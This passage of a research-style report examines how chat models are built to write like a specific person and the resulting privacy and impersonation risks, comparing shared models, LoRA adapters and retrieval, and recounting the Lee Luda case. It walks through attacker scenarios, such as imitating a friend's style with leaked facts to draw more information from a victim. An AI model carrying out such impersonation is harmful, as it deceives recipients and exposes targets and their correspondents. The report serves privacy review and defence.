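# Privacy and impersonation risks of chat models that write like a specific person

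## How a chat model is made to write like one person

A personalised dialogue model is a chat model conditioned on one person's data. The kind discussed here answers a new message with roughly the reply that person might have sent. People build such models to draft their own mail, to keep some trace of a dead relative, or to defraud a stranger's friends, and they use much the same technique for each. Someone can use the model to impersonate the person it copies, and the model can also reveal facts about that person and everyone who wrote to them.

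### Language models, training and prompts

A language model continues text by predicting one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or single characters, each turned into a number. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, describes how training works. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the correct text. The software then calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. After thousands or millions of rounds, the weights hold whatever the model has learned from its training text.

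Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a raw model into a helpful assistant, and the same procedure can train an assistant to imitate how one person writes email.

A prompt is the text a model receives when it is used: instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has added. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so an operator can keep a message out of future prompts by deleting it from the archive. If the message was used in training, deleting it does not undo its effect on the weights.

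### Speaking to a person and speaking as one

Much of what companies sell as personalisation adapts a model to its user without making it write like that person. An assistant may keep a note of its user's diet and preference for short answers, for example, but it still speaks as an assistant. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes personalisation, where the persona belongs to the user, from role-playing, where it belongs to the model, and surveys research on both. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) calls personalisation a kind of mirror image of its own subject, because a personalised system responds to the user and a mimetic model responds in the user's place.

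A model that speaks as its own user both adapts to that user and plays a persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a paper on digital twins, distinguishes these two tasks but combines them, using continuous modelling of the user and a long-term memory meant to keep the persona consistent. The label "personalised" on a product is therefore of little help to a reviewer, who learns more by asking whose name the text is sent under.

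### Style and facts in the same sentence

Suppose a friend texts Maya to ask whether she is coming to dinner on Thursday, and a model of Maya replies: "ugh no, physio again, knee's still wrecked. ask Tom, he's free most nights since him and Jo split". The lower case, the clipped sentences and the "ugh" are conversational style, meaning how a person writes whatever the subject. The reply also reveals a fact about Maya, her knee injury, and one about Tom and Jo, who may have told her about their separation in confidence and may not know the model exists. A filter for Maya's medical details would not remove the separation, and even a filter that removed every fact would leave a reply that sounds like her.

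Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Automatons*, similarly distinguish form (a target's appearance and style) from content (what the target might say or do). The two are hard to separate in practice. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025), in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, fine-tuned a small open model on the emails of two people in the Enron archive, a public collection of a failed energy company's mail. They then asked for an email telling a man named Drew that the sender's phone had broken and asking for a loan. The version in Jeff's style used brisk sentences. The version in Kay's style apologised for bothering him and added that she had only enough money for a beeper, a plausible detail that wasn't in the instruction.

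### Three ways of building one

The simplest method is to prompt an existing model, which needs no further training. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) collected 100 social media messages from each of six volunteers and used them to write prompts for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The volunteers' friends then chatted with the resulting clones.

Fine-tuning takes more preparation because each training example should pair an instruction with the right answer, and an ordinary mailbox holds only the answers. In Panza, the method that Iofinova and colleagues used for their Enron emails, a language model reads each genuine email and writes an instruction that could have produced it. The builder then trains on these pairs. Training on about 75 emails produced nearly as much word overlap with real mail as training on hundreds.

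A builder can also train on a chat history as it stands. Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi (2024), in *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts*, did this with nine years of instant messages between the first two authors, almost 1.4 million of them, with the consent of both. Each event in the record has a time *t*, a speaker *s* and a message *m*. The model learns to predict the next event from the history in that order:

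p(next event | history) = p(t | history) × p(s | history, t) × p(m | history, t, s)

The model predicts when someone will write next, who it will be, and what they will write. At run time, the software assigns one speaker label to the live user and lets the model write for the other. The formula does not specify which author to copy, so swapping the labels makes the model copy the other one.

The fine-tuned models also sometimes confused the two authors, writing as one of them about a sister only the other has. This makes it harder to check for leaks, since a statement that is false about the person being copied may be true of someone else in the data.

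### Where the person is stored

Whatever the method, the person ends up in one or more of four places:

- A user vector, which is a list of numbers that a shared model stores for one user ID and uses to reproduce that user's style.
- Per-user weights, meaning a whole model, or more often a small add-on called an adapter, that the builder has trained on one person's data alone.
- Retrieved messages. The software searches the person's past messages each time it writes a reply and places the most relevant ones in the prompt.
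- A written description of how the person writes and behaves. Packed as a portable file for AI agents, this is a persona skill.

One product may use several methods. For example, One PEFT Per User, a method that Iofinova and colleagues describe, combines per-user fine-tuning with retrieval. An operator who deleted the message archive would therefore still have the fine-tuned parameters, which encode the person's style and perhaps some facts from the messages.

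### The people involved

McIlroy-Young and colleagues name four roles: the target, the creator, the operator and the interactor. A privacy review needs two more, the correspondents and the attacker. The full cast, under the names used from here on, is:

- The target person, the real individual whose conversational style the model reproduces.
- Correspondents, whose messages to the target person are also in the data.
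- The builder, who gathers the data and makes the model.
- The operator, who runs it and decides where its messages go.
- The recipient, who reads those messages and may or may not know that a model wrote them.
- The outside attacker, who has no rightful part in any of this but may question the model, steal its files, or build a fresh copy from scraped or stolen text.

One person can hold several of these roles. Someone who builds a model of themselves from their own sent email is target person, builder and operator at once. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that privacy and consent then matter less and disclosure matters more. That is right for the target person, but it overlooks the correspondents, whose half of the conversation someone else chose to put into the model.

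### Leakage and impersonation

Leakage occurs when a model, its files or its replies reveal personal information to someone not entitled to it. Impersonation is using a model so that others think the target person wrote its messages.

Privacy leaks and impersonation can each happen without the other. The friends in the study by Liu and colleagues knew that they were talking to an AI, but the clone still served as what the researchers call a "personal wiki" of the target person, so it could reveal facts to people who shouldn't have them. Jeff's email to Drew, by contrast, would work as an imitation even if it leaked no facts.

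These risks are worse together, because an attacker can use leaked facts to make an imitation convincing and then use the imitation to get more facts. Iofinova and colleagues describe an attacker who picks one of the victim's acquaintances, imitates that person's style, and puts facts about the victim into the prompt. In Maya's case, an attacker who has learned about the separation from her model can write to Jo in Maya's voice and ask how she is holding up. Jo, believing she is talking to a friend, says where she is staying and that money is tight. The attacker adds her answer to the prompt, so the next message is better informed.

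McIlroy-Young and colleagues give two reasons to expect this from interactive models in particular. First, a scammer can use such a model to sustain a long exchange while posing as a trusted party. Second, people normally have to reveal something about themselves to learn private things about someone else, but with a model of that person they don't. In the paper's example, a job applicant rehearses with a model of the interviewer and learns, before the two have met, that the interviewer likes baseball, owns two dogs and went through a hard divorce.

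It is harder to establish how often any of this happens. The Enron emails show that the text is cheap to produce, but they don't show that Drew would pay. Bukingolts (2025), in *Mimetic AI Systems*, cites losses of about $200 million from deepfake fraud in the first quarter of 2025, but that total covers deepfakes generally, including cloned voices and faked video, so it is a poor guide to losses from imitated text.

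### Mimetic models

The most widely used concept for systems of this kind is the mimetic model, from a 2022 paper by McIlroy-Young and colleagues. They define it as an algorithm "trained on data from a specific individual in a given domain" and designed to predict and simulate that person's behaviour in new situations from the domain. Their first examples were chess engines that play like a particular person. A mimetic model targets one individual, generates new behaviour, and responds to other people or to a changing environment. This responsiveness separates it from most deepfakes, which present a fixed performance prepared in advance.

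They also name three properties that determine how much harm a model can do: fidelity (how closely it matches the target), modality (text, chess moves, images) and generality (how wide a range of situations it covers). Higher fidelity makes most of the problems worse. People will tend to read an accurate copy's mistakes as the target's own opinions, whereas they dismiss a crude copy as a caricature.

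Later authors broadened the concept. Bukingolts counts a system as mimetic if it draws on training, on examples supplied at run time, or on both. Under a literal reading of the 2022 wording, a general model that only reads someone's messages in its prompt has not been trained on that person. A company policy copied from that wording could therefore miss retrieval and written descriptions, two of the four places where a person can be stored. Olteanu and colleagues widened the target to include groups and invented characters, and added spectators, who watch the simulation without taking part.

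Bukingolts also uses "impersonation" more broadly than this report does. He includes imitations that only the operator sees, while this report uses the word only when someone else mistakes the messages for the target person's own.

### Legitimate uses, and how people feel about being copied

The most ordinary use of such a model is drafting its owner's mail. McIlroy-Young and colleagues call the model a force multiplier because it can answer more messages than its owner has time for. They also ask whether the owner should flag each message it writes, and whether it is deceptive to make the model more polite than its owner. An owner who reads every draft before sending it can catch private information that the model would otherwise leak, but automatic replies go out without that check.

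A workplace might want a model of a departing colleague so that successors can ask how things were done. The successors need the colleague's knowledge of the work and have little use for the jokes or the punctuation. A searchable archive without the private messages would serve most of that purpose without anyone speaking in the colleague's name. Such models could also replace workers. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a tutoring firm that uses a model of a popular tutor on sick days and then wonders whether it still needs the tutor. The same model can relieve people of drudgery, stand in for them when they choose to delegate, and displace them to their detriment, three uses that Olteanu and colleagues distinguish.

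The third use is remembrance. Iofinova and colleagues mention HereAfterAI, a company whose interactive bots resemble people who have died, such as a user's parent. These bots are meant to reproduce both the person's style and facts about them, and the person can no longer correct a reply or withdraw the model.

In a University of British Columbia study, Patrick Yung Kang Lee, Ning F. Ma, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon asked people how they would feel about being copied (UBC Computer Science, *AI cloning*, 2023). The team wrote in The Conversation that they presented 20 participants of varied ages and backgrounds with eight speculative scenarios and found three kinds of worry. The first, "doppelgänger-phobia", was fear of the clone and its misuse, including that it would exploit or displace the person's identity. The second, identity fragmentation, was a sense of losing one's uniqueness. The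 third, "living memories", was the worry that people who already knew the person might get a false picture of them or grow too attached to the copy. Reactions from 20 people to imagined products can show which worries exist, but not how common they are or whether they would outlast a month of use.

People who have tried a working copy of themselves often view the idea more favorably. Participants in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of mental health support, were generally positive and several wanted to keep using their copies, though one remained bothered that no real person was listening. In *Creating text-based AI clones of myself*, unexpected replies led people to question their own identity. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) raises the concern that routine use could make it harder for people to distinguish themselves from the model.

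In a later study from the same university, Liu and colleagues interviewed 14 potential target persons and 18 of their friends and contacts. The potential targets liked saving effort. Several friends resented it, and one said it could affect whether they wanted to continue the relationship. On privacy, one participant warned of "stalker tendencies", and another warned that someone could study the target through the clone and then manipulate them. Most participants did not raise privacy, because they assumed they would control what information the clone could access.

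## Choosing between one shared model and one model per person

How much control people keep over a model that imitates them depends largely on where the builder stores their data. If the builder trains one shared model keyed by user ID on everyone's data, nobody can later cleanly remove what it learned from one person. A per-user model keeps what it learned from each person in a separate file, which an operator can quickly delete but a thief can also quickly copy. A builder can add retrieval to either design, but must then store the person's old messages where the software can search them.

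### One shared model, with a vector for each user

Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) built an early and influential shared model, the Speaker Model, in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*. They trained it on six months of Twitter conversations by 74,003 users, who each took part in an average of about 92 conversational turns.

The model has an encoder, which condenses the incoming message into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the reply one word at a time. Both are LSTMs, a kind of network that predates the transformers behind today's chat models. An LSTM carries a running summary, *h*, from each word to the next. At step *t* the decoder combines that summary with the vector *e* for the current word and the user vector *v* for the selected user *u*:

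[i_t, f_t, o_t, l_t] = [σ, σ, σ, tanh] applied to W · [h_{t−1}, e_t, v_u]

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × l_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

*W* is a matrix of weights that all users share. The function σ maps a number to the range from 0 to 1, so i, f and o can set how much new material (l) enters the memory *c*, how much of the old memory stays, and how much of the memory affects the next word. The user vector enters the formula at every step, so it can influence every word of the reply.

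Training adjusts the user vector, the word vectors and *W* together, without anyone labelling the users by age or country. The user vector therefore holds whatever helps predict that person's replies. According to Li and colleagues, that can include dialect, age, gender and personal information. People who reply alike end up with similar vectors.

When the researchers asked "Where is your hometown?", a version without user vectors answered "I was born in Canada." With one user's vector, the model answered "I'm from England," and with another's, it answered "I'm from Texas." But its replies for a single user placed that person in Indonesia, England or Jakarta, depending on how the researchers worded the question. Human judges compared the Speaker Model's answers with those of the version without vectors and, excluding ties, found the Speaker Model more consistent 56.7% of the time. The model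 is too weak to fool most of a person's friends, but it matters here because most of the privacy questions below depend on its structure, in which users share common weights and each has a small vector.

The same paper has an extension that deserves a reviewer's attention. The Speaker-Addressee Model gives the recipient a vector too, and blends the pair into one:

V = tanh(W₁ · v_speaker + W₂ · v_recipient)

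The researchers trained this version on television scripts. When the speaker was set to Penny and the recipient to Leonard, its reply to "Do you love me?" was "Of course, I love you, Leonard." In a real deployment, each correspondent would also have a vector, and the model would hold information about how one named person treats another.

### A frozen model, with an adapter for each person

A builder could train a full copy of a model for every person, but a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs a far smaller file. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave an original weight matrix W₀ untouched and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

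h = W₀x + BAx

Here *x* is the input to one layer of the model and *h* is the layer's output. If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank, *r*, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of new weights for each matrix as r × (k + d), compared with k × d in the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 weights instead of about 16.8 million.

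*B* starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a trained checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB. A server can hold the base model in memory and swap adapters as requests arrive. It can also merge an adapter into the base model by storing W₀ + BA, which makes the model respond slightly faster. However, the merged copy keeps the person's data even after someone deletes the adapter file.

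Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, gave each user one such adapter and called the method One PEFT Per User. (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods to which LoRA belongs.) It works as follows:

1. The builder trains the base model on other users' data, so that it can do the task at all, and merges the result into the base weights.
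2. The builder freezes those weights.
3. For each target user, the builder trains a rank-8 adapter on that user's own history. The adapter changes only the query and value matrices, which a transformer uses when it weighs earlier words to predict the next one.
4. At run time the software loads the base model and plugs in the user's adapter, with or without retrieved items from the user's history.

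The tests used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and the 100 most active users in a public benchmark. The tasks included tagging films, rating products and paraphrasing tweets, but not conversation. The model tagged 47.8% of films as the user had without any personal data, and 60.0% with the adapter. The adapter helped less with tweet paraphrasing, which is closer to copying conversational style. It raised word overlap with the reference tweet from 0.527 to 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single retrieved tweet, with no adapter, raised it to 0.568. The best score, 0.581, came from combining the adapter with four retrieved tweets.

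Given these numbers, a builder who wants the closest likeness will want retrieval as well as an adapter, which complicates the paper's privacy argument. Tan and colleagues argue that adapters give users ownership of their models, and that a user who does without retrieval need not reveal their history to a service provider. This argument also assumes that the user trains and runs the adapter on hardware the provider cannot read. In the experiments, the researchers trained the adapters on their own server, and they do not report trying to attack them. They concede in their ethics statement that a personalised model "might inadvertently reveal personal details".

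### Retrieval, with or without training on the person

Despite its title, *One Chatbot Per Person* (Ma, Dou and colleagues, 2021) describes one network shared by all users. The network is given a different history for each person. Ma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that answers for a user named Tom while he is busy.

The network first condenses all of Tom's past replies into a general profile. It uses the profile when it reads a new message, so that "MAC" can mean a laptop to a programmer and lipstick to someone interested in fashion. It then compares the new message with old messages that Tom answered, and gives most weight to his replies to the similar ones. Finally, it writes the reply by mixing two sources of words:

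p(word) = p(general) × p(word | general) + p(copy) × p(word | copy)

The general source is the ordinary vocabulary. The copy source contains only words from Tom's past replies, so the model can copy any name, street or illness he mentioned in them.

Ma and colleagues trained one version of their model on about 300,000 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and another on 315,340 users of Reddit. On 100 Weibo examples, annotators judged that 56% of the model's replies reflected the user's history, compared with 25% for the Speaker Model and 84% for the users' real replies. One of the automatic scores, Persona Coverage, measures how many words a reply shares with the person's history and gives rare words more weight, so a diagnosis or an unusual surname would score better than "the" or "lol". A builder who tunes a model to raise this score therefore also rewards it for leaking private details.

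*RECAP* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2023) improved the search. Its model predicts a list of numbers representing the person's next reply, then finds the past replies closest to that prediction. One version matches meaning, another matches style using a tool meant to ignore content, and a mixed version takes half its results from each. A second network compresses ten retrieved replies into a short prefix of numbers that steers DialoGPT, a dialogue model pretrained on Reddit.

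Two annotators rated, on a scale from 1 to 3, whether replies seemed to come from the author of five sample texts. DialoGPT with no history scored 1.58, the style version of RECAP scored 2.03 and the real replies scored 2.47. Pasting the person's ten most recent replies in front of the conversation, without any search, scored 1.84. The annotators were one of the paper's authors and a friend of an author, and they rated only 100 examples, so the exact gaps mean little. In an automatic authorship test on the larger Reddit set, pasting scored 64.0%, RECAP 64.1% and real replies 66.2%, while guessing would score 50%. On that test, most of the likeness came from having the person's messages, and the search added very little.

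In the RECAP paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that someone might use their model to mimic people maliciously. They suggest storing each person's dialogue history locally, and they allow use of the model only on public datasets or with the consent of the people it mimics. Local storage can protect a history that an attacker does not yet have, but not messages the attacker has already obtained. The condition on use is also a problem because it allows the use of public posts without consent, and these are the easiest material for an impersonator to collect.

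### How much the user's data adds

Wu, Ma and Yang compared several of these approaches on the same data in *Personalized Response Generation via Generative Split Memory Network*. Their dataset, PER-CHAT, contains about 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs from a Reddit forum, along with information on 301,243 users. They collected each user's past comments and searched them for patterns to build a profile. For instance, they recorded a noun after "like" or "love" as a favourite. The profiles also cover pets, family, partner, residence, gender and more. A builder who uses such a profile therefore has to protect both the model and a file of stated and guessed facts.

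The main measure was perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text that a person really wrote. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | everything before it) )

If a model gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 50, its perplexity would be 50, as though it were choosing evenly among 50 options each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

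| Model | User data | Pretrained on dialogue | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | None | No | 110.9 |
| Speaker Model | User ID | No | 92.6 |
| Memory network | Past comments | No | 80.0 |
| Memory network | Profile | No | 75.6 |
| Split memory network | Profile and past comments | No | 72.2 |
| DialoGPT | None | Yes | 58.7 |
| DialoGPT | Profile and past comments | Yes | 36.8 |
| DialoGPT with split memory | Profile and past comments | Yes | 33.5 |

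Personal data accounts for only part of the drop in perplexity from 110.9 to 33.5. The last model was also pretrained on 147 million Reddit conversations, which alone brought perplexity down to 58.7. It is fairer to compare models with the same pretraining. Profile and comments cut perplexity by 35% without pretraining (from 110.9 to 72.2) and by 43% with it (from 58.7 to 33.5). Adding only a user ID cut perplexity by 17%, a modest gain that Wu and colleagues attribute to the large number of users.

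These results are dated because the version of DialoGPT in the RECAP experiments had 124 million weights, a small fraction of what even a modest current model has. The table is therefore a poor guide to how well a new system would copy someone, and it doesn't measure whether a friend would be fooled. It does show that facts and past messages helped these models much more than an ID did, which gives builders a reason to collect that data.

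### What 100,000 users would take up

Suppose a company wants to use Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to offer chatbots that each write like one of 100,000 people. The company stores the base weights once, which takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight.

A user vector as wide as the model's internal representations has 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, each vector takes about 8 KB, and 100,000 vectors take about 0.8 GB.

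For an adapter, the calculation uses the LoRA formula. Llama 3 has 32 layers. In each, the query matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the value matrix has 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs. At rank 8:

- query: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights
- value: 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 weights
- all layers: 32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872 weights

At two bytes per parameter, one adapter takes about 6.8 MB, and 100,000 of them take about 680 GB. That is 832 times as much as the vectors take, but it would still fit on one ordinary disk. Storing 100,000 full copies of the model would take 1,600 TB.

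Real files can be larger. Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) report in *Personalized Pieces* that One PEFT Per User needs 17 MB per person on Llama 2. That is the size of about 4.2 million weights at four bytes each. They also report about 20 minutes of training per user on one graphics processor for the product-rating task, where histories are long. At that rate, training adapters for 100,000 users would take almost four years on one processor, although the company could train many in parallel.

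The shared model is therefore cheaper, but not by enough to settle the choice. Its compact table of vectors is, however, easy to steal, since a departing employee could copy every user's vector and the model itself onto one cheap memory stick.

### Who can select an identity

A shared model takes a person's ID as an input. Li and colleagues picked ten users at random from their table and asked the model the same questions with each user's vector. The model works the same way whether the person choosing the ID is its owner, a researcher or a stranger, so any check on who may use an ID has to come from the software around the model.

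Users can still be identified when vectors replace their names. In *Personalized Language Model Learning on Text Data Without User Identifiers*, Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that if a phone sends a server the same vector with every request, that vector "functions as a new user ID". They propose that the phone send a slightly different vector each time, drawn from a range that overlaps with other users' ranges. They designed this method for services such as predictive keyboards, which adapt to a user without speaking as that user. It is less suited to models that imitate a person, because a reply that sounds unmistakably like Maya identifies her whatever vector the phone sent.

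A company that hosts everyone's adapters will normally load them by user ID. Even though each adapter is a separate file, an outsider who can change the ID in a request then gets the same result as with a shared model. Separate files help only if the owner keeps the file, or the key that unlocks it, somewhere the company's ordinary software cannot reach. A retrieval system selects a person's message archive instead of an adapter, and anyone who already has those messages can do the same without the company's help.

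### Whether one user's data can surface in another's replies

In the Speaker Model, some mixing between users is intentional. Li and colleagues give the example of two users who both sound British and so have similar vectors. One has said that he lives in the UK. The other has never said where she lives, but training on his answer makes the model more likely to answer "in the UK" for her too. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can answer questions for which it has no direct evidence.

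A borrowed answer reveals little when the group is as large as the British, but it could reveal more when the group is smaller. For example, if Maya and a colleague write alike, and only the colleague has told friends about a job offer in Leeds, Maya's copy might mention Leeds when someone asks about her plans. That would be false about Maya and would leak the colleague's private information. Li and colleagues did not test whether private facts cross over in this way, but Tanzer and colleagues' model attributed one person's sister to another, which shows that a fact can cross between two people.

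A separate adapter for each user blocks this route, because training on Maya's history never changes the colleague's adapter. There are two exceptions. First, One PEFT Per User trains the base model on other users' data, so whatever the model learns from them underlies everyone's adapter. A builder can avoid this by starting from a base model that has never trained on customers' messages. Second, separate adapters don't stop a user's model from revealing one correspondent's information to another. Tom and Jo's separation is part of Maya's history, so training may well put it into Maya's adapter.

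How well retrieval keeps people's data separate depends on its search filter. RECAP and One Chatbot Per Person search only the target person's history. Other systems deliberately use other people's data. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a competing model, MSP, which draws words from the past replies of similar users. A reviewer should therefore ask whose archives the search covers.

### What a thief gets from one stolen file

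At 6.8 MB, an adapter is small enough to email, and it needs only the base model to work. If the base is a public model such as Llama 3, a thief can download it, add the stolen adapter and have a working imitation of one person. The thief can then question it with no usage limits and no logs for the operator to inspect. A privately modified base would make a stolen adapter less useful, because the adapter is fitted to the weights it was trained with.

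A single user vector is much less useful to a thief, because its 4,096 numbers are meaningless without the matching weights, which the operator may never have released. But a thief who has broken into the server will probably take more than one row. The Speaker Model learns its user vectors as parameters of the network, so a normal saved checkpoint contains both the weights and the whole table, and stealing that one file exposes all 100,000 people.

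A retrieval archive is the single file that exposes the most facts if stolen. It holds the messages in readable form, including those from correspondents if the software stores both sides, so the thief doesn't need to know how to extract data from a model. The thief could also use the archive alone to build a new copy of the person by any of the methods above. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested what a stolen adapter reveals, so comparing it with a stolen archive depends on the attacks that measure leakage.

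### What deletion removes

When a user of a shared model asks to leave, the operator can delete the user's vector. Nobody can then select that identity, and the operator may be tempted to report the job done. But the common weights still include corrections from everyone's messages. In simplified form, with η as the size of a training step:

W_final = W_start − η × (corrections from user 1 + corrections from user 2 + … + corrections from user N)

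Deleting user 2's vector leaves that user's corrections in the shared weights. Subtracting those corrections would not exactly remove user 2's influence, because every later correction depended on weights they had already changed. Retraining without user 2 would certainly remove it, but training the Speaker Model took roughly a month on one graphics processor.

The traces left after a deletion may be very faint, because one user among 74,003 supplies a tiny part of the training data. The formula shows that some trace remains, but not that an attacker could read it. Li and colleagues did not test what remains.

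A person's corrections change only their adapter and leave the base model frozen. Deleting the adapter therefore removes everything the model learned from that person, provided the operator also deletes backups, merged copies and the messages used for training. But the adapter is also easy to steal, because all of this learning is stored in one removable file.

The most important difference between designs is whether the shared weights are trained on the person's texts, and a design with per-user vectors can avoid that. Ding and colleagues describe a simple version in which the phone freezes the language model and trains only the user's vector. Such a vector is in effect a very small per-user model, and deleting it is as clean as deleting an adapter. However, it probably produces a weaker likeness. When Tan and colleagues compared three kinds of add-on, the one that trains only a few extra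 input vectors usually performed worst and LoRA usually performed best. In Ding and colleagues' full method, the server later trains the shared model on the uploaded texts, which leaves traces of the person in the shared weights.

Deletion requests from correspondents are harder to handle. If Tom wants his messages out of Maya's model, deleting her whole adapter would remove more than he asked. The operator can instead remove his messages and any of Maya's replies that repeat them, then train a new adapter on the rest in minutes. With a shared model, the operator would have to retrain on everyone's remaining data. If the system uses only retrieval, the operator just has to edit the archive.

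### Whether the model can copy someone it never trained on

The Speaker Model has no vector for a person who was absent from its training data, so someone has to train one before the model can copy that person. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer retrieval. The limitation gives some protection, since the operator decides who gets a vector.

Adapters offer less protection of this kind. The base model's training data doesn't have to include the person's writing, so anyone with their messages and a graphics processor can train an adapter. Retrieval offers the least protection. Liu and colleagues trained RECAP on 100,000 Reddit users and tested it on 10,000 others, whom it could imitate from their past replies with no further training. The operator of such a model cannot rely on a list of enrolled users to prevent copying, because anyone who can paste in a person's messages can,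 for practical purposes, enroll that person.

### Per-Pcs, a design in between

*Personalized Pieces*, or Per-Pcs, is meant to keep adapters separate while using fewer resources, by building each new user's adapter from parts of other people's. In their experiments, Tan, Liu and Jiang sorted potential sharers into 50 groups of people with similar histories and chose the most active user in each. They trained an adapter for each sharer and cut it into pieces, one for each place where the adapter changes the model. They then trained a small "gate" for each piece on the sharer's history, so that the gate responds to text like the sharer's.

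To add a new user, the software runs that person's history through the model. At each position, it compares the model's internal activity with the gates, then picks the pieces whose gates match best and blends them. This requires no training, and the system stores only a list of piece numbers and blending weights for the new user. The researchers report about 38 times less storage and 7 times less computing time than One PEFT Per User, with similar scores on the same kind of tasks. Like the earlier paper, this one does not test conversation.

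The paper claims that letting sharers contribute only part of their adapters helps protect their privacy. Sharing 20% of the pieces performed about as well as sharing all of them, but the paper reports no attack that tries to recover a sharer's data from the pool. Sharing fewer pieces limits how much of the adapter other people receive, but the shared pieces could still reveal private information because each piece and its gate come from training on a real person's history. The method of choosing sharers adds to the concern because it picks the most active user in each group, who has the most history to expose. Reviewers should treat the privacy claim as plausible but unproven until someone attacks the pool and publishes the result.

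When adapters are built from pieces that people share, removing one person's contribution is easier than in a jointly trained model but harder than with separate adapters. If a sharer leaves, the operator can delete that person's pieces, but must then rebuild every adapter that used them and find any stored copies of the old adapters.

### Comparing the designs

Separate adapters on a base model that has never trained on users' messages are the better default for a person who might later change their mind. The operator can honour a withdrawal without retraining everyone's model, and a stolen file exposes one target person and their correspondents instead of the whole user base. However, the operator needs more storage and must guard thousands of files that each work on their own. Adding retrieval gives a closer likeness, but it also gives anyone who breaks in a way to get the original messages.

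| Question | Shared model trained on all users | Adapter on a frozen base | Retrieval from a message archive | Per-Pcs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can select an identity? | Anyone who can set the user ID | Anyone who can load the file, or set the ID on a server that hosts it | Anyone who can search the archive or supply the messages | Anyone who can load the user's list of pieces |
| Can one user's data surface in another's replies? | Yes, through common weights and similar vectors | Not through the adapter, but the base may hold other users' data | Only if the search covers other users or the network trained on them | Possibly, since each adapter contains sharers' pieces |
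| What does one stolen file give a thief? | A vector alone gives little; a full checkpoint gives everyone | A working copy of one person, if the thief has the base | Readable messages and the means to build a copy | A user's list gives little without the pool; the pool holds parts of many sharers |
| What does deletion remove? | The selectable identity, but not traces in common weights | All training on that person, once backups and merged copies are gone | The messages, but not traces in a network that trained on them | A user's list, or a sharer's pieces once the operator rebuilds the adapters that used them |
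| Can it copy people unseen in training? | Not until someone trains a vector for them | Yes, after a short training run | Yes, at once | Yes, without training, from their history |
| Storage for 100,000 users of Llama 3 8B, besides the base | About 0.8 GB | About 680 GB | Depends on the length of the histories | Far less than separate adapters, plus the pool |

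## Establishing permission and legal duties

Whether a builder may use a conversation depends on everyone who wrote it. If Maya wants a model of herself and hands over her chat history, she can give permission for her own messages, but not for the ones Tom and Jo wrote for her to read.

### The other half of the conversation

A builder can start by leaving out everything that correspondents wrote. Panza, the email method that Iofinova and colleagues used, needs only the mail its owner has sent. This keeps Tom's words out of the training data, but Maya's own messages can still reveal facts about him, such as "He's free most nights since him and Jo split." To keep Tom's private life out of the model, someone has to read through Maya's messages and cut the statements about other people. Otherwise, the builder has to ask Tom for permission to use what she wrote about him.

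Tanzer and colleagues had only two authors to ask, and both agreed, but ten years of messages on a phone may involve hundreds of people, some of whom have died, changed their number or fallen out with the owner. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, argues that every participant must agree before anyone collects a messenger conversation. Few people could meet that strict standard when building a model from a full chat history. A builder can come close by asking the people who appear most often, then dropping every conversation with someone who refuses or doesn't answer. Silence is a poor sign of agreement, since a correspondent who has never heard of such models has no reason to object to one.

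The request also has to be specific. Tom may accept Maya's model picking up one of his jokes but object strongly if it can quote him to Jo. He needs to know whether the software will train on his messages or look them up, who will be able to question the model, and whether it might write to him.

### Lee Luda

The best-documented case of a company skipping these questions comes from South Korea. Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, ran an app called Science of Love, whose users paid to upload their conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk and learn how much affection the messages showed. The company also collected messages through a second app, Text At. In December 2020 it launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. More than 750,000 people used the chatbot in less than a month, according to *South Korea*, an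 account of the case by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of the two apps, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also found that the company had built a response database from about 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent to people they knew. Luda replied by picking one of these messages and repeating it.

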